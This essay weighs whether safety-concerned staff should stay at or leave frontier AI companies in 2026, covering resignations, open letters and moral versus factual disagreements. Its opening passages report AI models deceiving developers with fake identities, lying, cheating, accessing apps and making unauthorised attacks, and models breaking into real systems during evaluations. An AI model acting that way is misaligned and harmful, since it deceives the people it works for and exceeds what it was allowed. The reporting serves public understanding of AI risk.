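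The delay was short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, less than four weeks later, and confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level. OpenAI had promised to reduce the danger before releasing such a model, and said it had done so by strengthening its protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. Other models had meanwhile used most of the computing power that the restrictions freed, so the pause did little to slow the company as a whole. In late September AISI reported that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers.

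The government has restricted frontier models more harshly than the companies have. In June the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, which must have cost Anthropic a lot. The shutdown counts against the belief that nobody can stop a frontier model, though it isn't evidence of restraint by Anthropic.

OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra's successor is harder to dismiss. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer event,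 and some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was easier for OpenAI than it would have been for most companies. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released Astra at the start of the month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and investors had begun to react badly to news about safety failures, so caution was largely in OpenAI's own interest. Jackson still gives the company a fair bit of credit, but worries that Anthropic might exploit the delay and that Google, Meta and xAI have huge incentives to push ahead regardless.

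Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more responsible company, and five years later OpenAI canceled a flagship model on safety grounds. Perhaps Anthropic's example, or the fear of losing safety-minded staff and customers to it, made OpenAI more careful, which would be a success for the race to the top. Or OpenAI may have been this careful all along, and the founders overestimated how much safer the world would be with them in the lead. The cancellation is consistent with both explanations.

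OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of any model in Gray Swan's tests. A few weeks' delay may have led to a much better-behaved model, or OpenAI may have become better at training models to pass that kind of test.

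## Do concerned staff achieve more by staying or by leaving?

If an AI company is careful partly because it fears losing its worried staff, those staff have some power over it. They can use that power by staying and arguing, or by leaving and saying publicly why. In the autumn of 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI did both within a few weeks of each other, which allows a rough comparison.

### Three people who left

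Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September, after only four months there and a longer period at OpenAI. Anthropic employees' shares don't begin to vest until they have worked there for six months, so he gave his up, and Axios' *Scoop* quotes him as having nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which someone trying to raise the value of either would not say.

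Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that anyone under pressure to race has to cut corners. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it very well but thought they had to get there first because no rival would be as responsible. His complaint was therefore largely about this argument and how believing it affects a company.

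Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team when Coxon resigned, and he called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton chose METR because he doubts politicians will restrain AI companies while outsiders cannot see what the companies are doing. He wrote that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as accidents, and let outsiders check their safety plans against a minimum standard. He would count even holding AI progress at its present pace as a win. His new job lets him keep doing technical work without helping to build AI systems, but it depends on companies giving him access.

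David Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public at the start of October. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he said AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and called for the sort of rigour found in nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI works by trial and error. It releases models, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails, which he said guarantees occasional failures that get bigger as the models get more capable. Trial and error is a good way to improve a product if people can survive the errors. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening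 its safety measures.

Robinson's career complicates both the case for staying and the case for leaving. He had about as good a position as a safety-minded employee could ask for, and by his own account it wasn't enough to fix the culture. But only someone who had stayed that long could have written the essay.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left the same month. A group of whistleblowers then published a letter objecting that agreements they had signed as employees stopped them from saying more. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that the company said it was removing some of the harsher terms after the news site Vox reported on them, and that it set up an anonymous hotline. This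 was a small change, but one of the few that anyone can trace fairly directly to people who left and the press coverage around them.

### Those who stayed and agreed

Two people still at Anthropic replied to Coxon almost at once, and neither contradicted him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes him at length, including his belief that Anthropic "is trying its best". But he added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (getting it to do what people want) and is not clearly on track to have one.

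Samuel Marks explains more fully why people carry on, attributing it to a mixture of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise misuse the technology or build it less safely. Founders usually emphasize the second reason, so when an employee names both, it is harder to treat rivals as the whole explanation. Marks describes the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making models good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

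Neither Hubinger nor Marks had to resign to say this, which weakens the idea that staff must choose between keeping their jobs and speaking out. But Calcalistech reports Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private, so the two men may be unusual. They also work at a company that presents itself as the most worried about AI.

Many more employees had spoken earlier that summer, when staff of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison noted 1,324 a few days later. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress, and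 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

The letter asked for the ability to slow down and left the decision about when to do so for later. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the launch, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and included people who don't work on models, so support among researchers was probably higher. Well-known researchers signed more often than the rest.

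Signing a letter beside one's own chief executive takes little courage, and the signers gave up far less than Coxon did. But the letter is hard to replace as a political statement, and former staff could not have sent it. A government can dismiss outside critics as ignorant or hostile, but it would be odd to tell more than a thousand of the industry's own employees, including Amodei, that they don't understand the product.

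### What followed Coxon's warning and what it caused

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). Leike's had drawn 6.1 million in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's letter got about a million in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

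Much of the companies' own restraint came before Coxon's post, so Coxon cannot be credited with it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some evaluations over the summer after their models broke into real computer systems. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI had also paused parts of its model development after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared four days after Coxon's post, but he had already signed the July letter, and in so short a time the post more plausibly hastened the essay than changed his mind. The companies also kept developing models. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, as Nolan noted.

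Even the attention wasn't all Coxon's doing. The columnist Matthew Yglesias, who had followed AI safety for years, writes in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026) that he thought little of the resignation at first, but that it became a huge national story after the Hugging Face breach. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres that spring, mainly over local building and electricity bills, so many were already receptive to bad news about AI companies.

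Lichtenberg also considers what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and more people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore not evidence of whether Coxon is right, and a similar post next year might attract little attention.

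Unlike in the earlier departures, current staff confirmed Coxon's warning, and it carried further as a result. Without support from Hubinger and Marks, Anthropic's defenders could have called him a junior researcher who had been there for four months and admitted seeing nothing improper. That was much harder to say once the head of alignment science had agreed with him. But Hubinger had held his views for years without causing a national argument, so it took both a resignation and confirmation from staff who had stayed to cause one. It is probably impossible to say how much each contributed.

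The value of the result is also uncertain. Forlini complained that Coxon never said what anyone was supposed to do. The Treasury held that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The warning was seen 150 million times, including by people who wanted to discredit it. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of attacks accusing former employees and safety groups of running a paid influence campaign. He thinks industry insiders did much to promote these attacks, and says their arguments won over several politicians and the White House.

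### Bengio's appeal

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further than Coxon and asked other people to leave. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published on 8 October, is addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had "trained on my work". He wrote that he wasn't judging those who stay, and conceded that "there are real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He asked the researchers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink.

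Bengio argues against staying because safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the two usual excuses for racing, that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others because only it will behave morally. As he reads the evidence, no country or company is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to develop, so it hardly matters which of them wins. He also doesn't expect enough regulation in time.

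Bengio has an interest in whether staff leave. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that it lacks time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio was open about this, and having jobs to fill doesn't make him wrong, but it means he is proposing a move from one research programme to another. A researcher deciding whether to follow him needs to know whether LawZero's approach will work, and whether the companies that train the largest models would ever adopt a method developed there. His case also partly resembles the founders' argument, because he too thinks that nobody else is building AI safely and that his organisation should do it instead, though LawZero doesn't answer to shareholders.

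Earlier in the year he had described the opposite view fairly, telling Fortune (2026) that leaders at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must remain at the frontier to do any good with AI.

### If nobody manages to stop the race

Three weeks after Bengio's appeal, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued against this kind of advice in *Against SURA* (2026). He distinguishes two plans. Plan A is a global pause, ideally for decades. Plan C applies if nobody achieves one. The companies that take alignment seriously would build up the longest lead they can, stop together just before superintelligence, use that time for safety research with the help of very advanced models, and release the result at the last moment before a careless rival catches up. Alexander calls this dangerous, but can't think of much better without a pause.

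Alexander uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that worried companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit, even from safety jobs and even if their company is better than its competitors. He supports working for a pause, but he objects that if careful people left the careful companies, it would ruin Plan C while improving the odds of Plan A only slightly, if at all.

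Suppose the chance of a pause in AI development is 20%, and that things go well 90% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one. A safety researcher raises the chance of success without a pause by *s* if she stays, and raises the chance of a pause by *d* if she leaves. Staying adds 0.8*s* to the overall chance that things go well, because her work matters only in the 80% of cases with no pause. Leaving adds 0.4*d*, because a pause raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. Leaving therefore achieves more only if *d* is more than twice *s*.

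If things instead go well only 10% of the time without a pause, leaving adds 0.8*d* and staying adds 0.8*s*, so she should leave whenever *d* is larger than *s*. *s* is probably smaller in this case too, because her research is less likely to work. This is why people who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race keep telling others to quit, while people who think it is merely difficult often don't, even though the two groups may agree completely about how much publicity a resignation gets.

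For most employees *d* must be tiny, since most resignations go unnoticed. But Coxon wasn't famous either, and nobody could have predicted in August that his departure would reach the Senate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a pause probably won't happen and that many of humanity's chances depend on managing without one. But he denies that leaving and raising the alarm hurts those chances much. Public alarm may also make the careful companies more willing to stop when the time comes. If so, *d* and *s* don't compete as neatly as they do in the arithmetic. He thinks reasonable versions of SURA probably help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

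Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good guys, and that we should therefore build it as fast as we can. He prefers to judge a policy by what would happen if everybody adopted it, a test he learned partly from Alexander's own older essays. Plan C does badly on this test because every company can cast itself as the careful one. Alexander could reply that Plan C is meant for when cooperation has failed, so it can't be expected to depend on cooperation. But employees help decide whether cooperation fails, and those who stay to widen their company's lead make that failure more likely.

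That last point applies mainly to people who make models more powerful. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, defends only safety jobs. He takes seriously the worry that today's safety methods may not work on superintelligence, and that they speed companies up by making current models fit to release. These methods might also prevent a frightening but survivable accident that would have persuaded governments to act. Halberstadt thinks these worries give an independent researcher good reason to choose another topic, but don't justify turning down a safety job, because someone equally talented who doesn't care about extinction would take it. The worried candidate could at least steer the work towards methods that might work on superintelligence. This argument holds even if the runner-up is less talented, as long as they would care less about extinction.

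### Whether the job changes the person

All of this assumes that the person inside can still judge when to leave. The pause campaigner Holly Elmore and the writer Joe Rogero argue that working at an AI company changes people who join to make it safer. If they are right, a worried researcher who plans to leave once things get bad enough may never decide that they have.

Money is the most obvious possible source of bias, and readers argued about equity under Joe Carlsmith's post on joining Anthropic. Anthropic's planned share sale could value the company at close to $2 trillion. An employee with 0.001% of the company would then hold $20 million in shares, and she would lose $2 million if a slowdown cut the company's value by a tenth. That could make arguments against slowing down more convincing to her even if she isn't greedy. Promising to give the shares away helps less than it seems to,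 because someone who plans to fund AI safety with them still wants the price to rise. Resigning doesn't remove the interest either, since people keep their vested shares, as Coxon did with OpenAI's.

Bengio's history suggests that people can rationalize their work without a financial motive. He says that for years he fell into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* he recalls feeling good about his research while "somehow looking the other way" about catastrophe. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to frighten anyone. Those reasons were respectable at the time, which is why motivated reasoning is so hard to notice in oneself.

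What company staff say about extinction, though, doesn't suggest that their jobs have made them complacent about it. Hubinger puts the chance above 10%, and Marks says that more senior employees tend to be more worried. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also points out that the heads of the companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Coxon's worry seems to have grown on the job. In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, he said it takes time to absorb emotionally that the whole thing might go wrong.

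This is decent but not conclusive evidence against the crudest version of the charge, because Anthropic hires people who were already worried, and nobody knows how worried they would be now if they had gone elsewhere. A job could also distort other beliefs. An employee can keep the same estimate of the danger and still come to think that rivals are worse, that a slowdown is impossible and that her own team is making the difference. Those beliefs justify staying, and they are hard to check. Coxon described something similar, what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help justify pushing ahead. Before he left, he talked to many colleagues, who broadly agreed with him about the danger. He said they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race was happening and that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

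Research on information cascades offers a more charitable explanation than greed for why concerned staff stay. Lichtenberg explains that once enough people have visibly acted on a belief, later observers rationally set aside their own judgement and copy the group. People in an office can see hundreds of thoughtful colleagues come to work each morning, but not how many of them are close to resigning. A doubtful newcomer and her colleagues may therefore each assume that the others have thought the decision through.

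Colleagues and incomes can bias people outside the companies too. Somebody known for a warning has a reason to go on believing it, and a campaigner whose friends all think that insiders have sold out will find it hard to say that a particular insider is right to stay. So the risk of corrupted judgement isn't enough by itself to show that anyone should leave. It is a better reason for staff to decide early what would make them leave. Halberstadt recommends that people taking safety jobs state their red lines publicly before they start, so that colleagues and strangers will notice if they cross one. A useful red line has to be specific, such as "I'll leave if the company releases a model that its own evaluators said to hold back", because applying a vague one like "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless" depends on the judgement that may have shifted.

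He also suggests that colleagues resign together. Someone who resigns alone uses up all their bargaining power at once, but a team that credibly threatens to resign can succeed without anyone leaving. Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain have voted to unionise, which the newsletter Obsolete describes as a first for a frontier AI company. Doubtful employees can also learn from such a vote how many of their colleagues want more say over what they build, without anyone giving up shares.

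## Which disagreements are factual and which are moral

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger agree that AI might kill everyone and that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to prevent it, yet Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. They may disagree about what a resignation achieves, or about whether a person should take part in such work even if resigning achieves nothing.

A thought experiment can help separate factual disagreements from moral ones. Suppose someone who approves or disapproves of a company's work learned that, if the company stopped, a less careful one would certainly do the same work. Then suppose she learned instead that nobody would. If her verdict differs between the two cases, it depends on facts about what other companies would do, and if it stays the same, it probably rests on a moral principle.

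In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, Samin wrote that ordinary professional ethics forbids releasing ever stronger AI when one's own chief executive gives it a double-digit chance of causing extinction. A commenter asked him to imagine an Anthropic employee who puts the risk at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company builds it instead. The commenter added, correctly, that arguing over those numbers is very different from arguing that nobody should ever build AGI. A reply pointed out that, on those numbers, Anthropic lowers the risk by building AGI only if it gets there first and the others then don't build it at all. If a rival builds it afterwards anyway, and the two dangers are independent, the total risk is about 40% (1 − 0.85 × 0.7), which is higher than the 30% risk if only the rival builds it.

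The test isn't always reliable. A verdict can stay the same because of another factual belief rather than a moral principle. Yann LeCun, for example, thinks doom is very unlikely, so he has little reason to care whether the builder is careful. A follow-up question can help, such as whether the speaker would change her mind if a careful company could cut the risk from 30% to 1%. A verdict that changes can still involve a moral rule, since some deontologists allow people to break a rule when enough is at stake.

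### Eight positions

Here are eight public positions, with "unclear" wherever the person's statements don't settle the answer.

| Position | What would happen otherwise | Moral principle | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman in 2015: build** | Nobody can stop AI, and Google might get there first | Bring about the better result | Proof that someone could stop AI, perhaps. Unclear whether he would have built it for its benefits alone |
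| **Anthropic's founding case: build** | Powerful AI is coming, and less careful developers would lead | Accept a risk in order to lower the total | Proof that the company speeds up the race too much. Unclear whether the absence of rivals would be enough |
| **Carlsmith: join, for safety work** | Some rivals would go ahead regardless | Mostly results, with some weight for moral rules | For the company, having no such rivals. For his own job, proof that his work doesn't help |
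| **Hubinger: stay** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Coxon: leave** | Any company under pressure to race cuts corners | Don't gamble with other people's lives | Unclear |
| **Benton: leave** | Less conscientious people replace those who stop | Taking part in a harm counts against a person | Unclear |
| **Bengio: leave** | No company is ready to build it safely, so it hardly matters who wins | Don't help to push humanity towards the brink | Proof that one company could build it safely |
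| **Elmore: don't join** | Unclear, though she expects the job to change the person | Unclear | Proof that staff keep their judgement, perhaps |

Many entries in the table are "unclear" because people explaining a decision in public rarely mention what would reverse it. For example, Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's post as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but Hubinger gave no reason for staying beyond his belief that Anthropic is trying its best. He might think that a worse company would take Anthropic's place, or that his own research helps whoever builds superintelligence, and a critic would need to answer those two reasons differently.

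Carlsmith comes closest to answering the test's question directly. His verdict on the companies depends on the race, but his verdict on his own job doesn't, because he thinks safety work can be worth doing even at a harmful company. The test therefore has to be applied to each verdict separately, even when the same person holds both.

The founders' positions are hard to classify as factual or moral. Dario Amodei also wants powerful AI for its benefits, so proof that the Chinese government had stopped pursuing it might remove one of his arguments without changing his mind.

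Bengio's verdict barely depends on which rival would win, but his reason is mostly factual. In a 2026 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said of the companies that "even when they're led by people with goodwill, it's a question of survival". If competition forces a well-meaning company to behave like the others, replacing it with a less careful one changes little. Benton similarly writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

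Benton also writes that the companies are on track to "impose" an unprecedented level of risk on society, which sounds more like an objection of principle. Coxon and Samin combine the two kinds of objection in the same way. Samin appeals to professional ethics and also says that Anthropic's part in the race makes everyone's death both more likely and sooner. Holding both views isn't dishonest, but if a defender disproves the claim about the race, the critic will still object, and the defender may feel that the critic has changed the subject. Critics would save time by saying in advance which objections they would still hold if the facts about Anthropic turned out better than they believe.

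Some critics could reasonably refuse to take the test, because it assumes that someone else would do the work, and they want to change that. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. If enough of them did, the assumption might no longer be true. Bengio wants rules that bind every company at once, which would have the same effect.

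### Whether other people's racing is an excuse

In a long exchange in Samin's thread, two people set the facts aside and still disagreed about whether a plan like Anthropic's could be right. The plan's defender, who wouldn't vouch for the company itself, wanted to judge acts by their consequences, especially when extinction was possible. Ben, a critic of Anthropic, thought that racing to build a machine that might cause extinction was wrong even where it seemed to help. He imagined an assassin who means to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other, and thought that anyone who accepted the offer should still face prosecution for murder.

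The defender thought racing was crucially different from murder, because if you decline to murder someone, he normally goes on living, but if you decline to race, somebody else may build AGI and everyone may die anyway. Ben replied that even when several people are already planning to murder a man, you still must not try to murder him by a method slightly less likely to work.

So Ben's verdict stays the same even if a less careful company would otherwise do the work, whereas the defender's would change if no one else would do it. The defender thinks a person who was the only one able to cause extinction and pushed on regardless would be acting very recklessly, because stopping would bring the risk to zero. Anthropic can't bring it to zero, so the defender wanted it to do whatever lowers the risk most.

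They also disagreed about a fact. Ben thought that if Anthropic shut down a business worth billions for fear of causing extinction, the public and the staff of other companies would take the danger much more seriously. The defender doubted that rivals would change much. Ben said that settling this question wouldn't change either person's mind.

But even this argument was partly factual. Ben defended his rule partly by saying that people can't work out all the consequences of what they do, so they get better results by refusing to cross certain lines. The defender replied that he and Ben were then still arguing about consequences, now those of adopting a rule. The defender was right, and so part of Ben's case is open to evidence. Historians could, in principle, compare people who made exceptions for themselves in an emergency with people who refused to. Ben's example was a general who is sure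 that war is inevitable and therefore never takes responsibility for starting one.

The defender's best counterexample was nuclear weapons. Holding them risks catastrophe, and the defender favoured mutual disarmament, but thought one country shouldn't disarm while its enemies stayed armed. Another commenter in the thread had pointed out that the incentives are different. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, neither wants to use them, whereas an AI company profits by developing its models further than its rivals. A country can also keep a warhead in a silo for decades, but much of the danger from a superintelligence would begin as soon as somebody built one.

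Ben and the defender came closest to a purely moral disagreement when they discussed an imaginary country with two parties, where the supporters of both want to commit genocide against their neighbours. Ben thought it would be wrong to found a third party with the same kind of supporters but wiser leaders. The defender was entirely comfortable with founding one if it made genocide less likely. More facts about the country wouldn't settle their disagreement.

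A bystander trying to explain Ben's view, without endorsing it, suggested that a company might answer the moral objection by saying loudly what it was doing and asking the public to shut the whole industry down. If the public let it carry on, that would be something like consent. Silence is weak evidence of consent, but on this view the strength of the objection still depends partly on how frank a company is, which outsiders can check. Amodei has done part of what the bystander suggested by asking for laws to slow the industry, though he opposes a general pause.

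### Whether blame depends on belief

People who agree that the work is wrong can still disagree about how much to blame the people doing it. In a LessWrong discussion of how bluntly to speak about AI danger, one commenter wanted to denounce the industry's staff, including those in safety jobs, as evil and to offer them redemption later if they blew the whistle. One of the commenter's reasons was credibility, since nobody will believe a parent who says that somebody is threatening her children but won't say a word against him.

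A capabilities researcher at Anthropic replied that most people at AI companies range from unremarkable people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people trying their best. The researcher argues that merely taking the job usually breaks no moral rule, because the people who take it don't believe it does the harm that critics think it does. The researcher would instead blame people for specific acts, such as breaking a commitment or hiding their real opinions to win favour. The researcher expects the work at Anthropic to reduce extinction risk overall, but sees a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful.

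The researcher is commendably frank in giving that 25%, but the defence also depends on how large the good and the harm would be. If the work does good in three cases out of four, it is worthwhile on average as long as the harm in the fourth is less than three times the good in each of the others. Someone who describes the possible harm as immense can't assume it is that small. The researcher also thinks capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world, so the verdict on Anthropic rests on a factual judgement, and would presumably change if the researcher learned that Anthropic was no safer than its rivals.

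Critics answered that ignorance doesn't always excuse people. They argued that someone who works hard to elect a politician he thinks is principled, and then sees that politician cause thousands of deaths, has some duty to help put things right. The researcher agreed, and accepted that negligence or wilful ignorance might be the main moral failing of many people at AI companies. That seems a fairer charge than evil, and it becomes harder to rebut as the warnings become more public.

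Whether stigma would work is a factual question, separate from who else would build AI. The commenter who wanted to denounce people said that years of friendly persuasion had failed, and pointed to the stigma now attached to the tobacco industry. Someone else preferred to call the work evil rather than the person, because calling a person evil makes it harder for him to change his mind gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, the sort of person the campaign was meant to deter, wrote that it made him less willing to talk to the people behind it. He is only one person, and he might say this even if the stigma was having some effect on his colleagues.

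### Disagreements about how to decide

Some disputes are about who has to prove their case, and only indirectly, if at all, about the race or right and wrong. In Samin's thread, a supporter of Anthropic told critics to produce a model with numbers showing that the company is a bad bet or admit that they were confused. One critic answered that some moral considerations are hard to put into numbers. The critic suggested imagining how people would react if they understood what the companies were doing, and expected riots around the world. The supporter's side reasonably replied that nobody rioted against the inventors of nuclear weapons. But the public learned of the worst close calls with those weapons only much later.

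Nobody has the numbers that the supporter asked for, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. It seems reasonable to put that burden on the companies, since they expose everyone else to danger and hold most of the evidence. This is less help to an engineer with a job offer, because she has to accept or decline by Friday and will be acting on a guess either way.

People also disagree about how far to trust a conclusion that benefits the person who reaches it. Under Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic, a commenter who owns shares in the company admitted to many sources of bias, including a secure, high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know, but was sure that the shares contributed only a tiny part of their total bias. That may be true, but a high-status job at Anthropic also gives someone a reason to think well of the company.

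Invented numbers can show how large the discount might be. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that joining the company does good. If it does, 90% of thoughtful people who study the matter will say so, whether or not the company pays them. If it doesn't, 30% of people with nothing to gain will still say that it does, and so will 60% of people whom the company pays. When somebody with nothing to gain approves of joining, the outsider should raise her estimate to 75%. An employee's approval is still evidence, but it should raise her estimate only to 60%.

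This discount applies less to Coxon's warning, because he gave up his Anthropic shares. But a defender of safety work at the companies complained that critics are selectively cynical, arguing that theoretical researchers at non-profits also have pleasant jobs that depend on the companies' methods failing.

A third kind of dispute is over whether a person chooses only for herself or for everyone in the same position. One machine-learning expert in the discussion of Samin's posts had given up capabilities work about ten years earlier and still couldn't say what difference it made. He had thought of several good ideas years before others did, but he might have carried them out badly. Perhaps hundreds of people had similar doubts about the companies, which might have wanted to hire ten of them. Another commenter guessed that AGI would be delayed by five to ten years if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google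 DeepMind all stopped. So the effect of refusing looks either too small to measure or enormous, depending on how many people's refusals one counts.

Better forecasts won't tell an engineer which of these to count. It also isn't obvious who is in "the same position". If everyone who builds frontier AI refused, the danger would end, but if only those who fear extinction refused, they would leave the companies to people who don't. Critics of the companies tend to have the larger group in mind, while people defending safety jobs have the smaller one. The smaller group is probably the right one if an engineer wants to know what her refusal would indicate about other people's choices, since people who think there is no danger won't reason as she does. But a rule that society could publicly ask everyone to follow has to cover the larger group.

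### What surveys can show

There is little evidence about which of these reasons actually move people. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered especially well informed whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also make AI more powerful. It chose people with a range of views, and 11 replied. It published their advice anonymously, which probably made them franker.

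Those replies are a useful collection of arguments, but they can't show how common each one is. 80,000 Hours picked the people it asked for their knowledge and variety, and half of them didn't answer. The question was also about what other people should do, and a researcher who recommends a job because it reduces risk may have taken his own because the work was interesting.

80,000 Hours said it was hugely uncertain about the ethical considerations that decide whether jobs in frontier AI are permissible. It guessed that it was right to recommend them sometimes, but said it could easily change its mind. One consideration it gave was that many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. Bernard Williams would have rejected this equivalence, and so would anyone who believes in a constraint against imposing risks.

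The discussion below the guide shows how easily people can answer a moral argument with a factual one. A reader compared the jobs to joining the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10% chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. A member of 80,000 Hours replied that AI companies were different, because a careful leading project might greatly reduce the risk of extinction. That would be a good reply if it were true and only results mattered, but the reader may not have accepted either premise.

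Larger surveys have covered other questions. The one Scott Alexander cites was about how likely extinction is, not why anyone takes a job. Signatures on the *Pacing the Frontier* letter show that many staff want the world to be able to slow down, but someone could want that and have nearly any reason for staying. The other evidence is mostly individual accounts, such as Coxon's and Samuel Marks's. Samin says that dozens of people who do capabilities work at Anthropic wouldn't do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, their choice depends heavily on a factual belief about which company is safer.

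No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of frontier staff why they stay. A good survey could ask whether they would keep their jobs if an equally careful person were certain to replace them, and whether they would still want their company to build superintelligence if no other company could. People might give flattering answers, so it would help to also ask how they think their colleagues would answer. Anyone who said yes to the question about superintelligence would need a justification other than that a less careful rival would otherwise build it.
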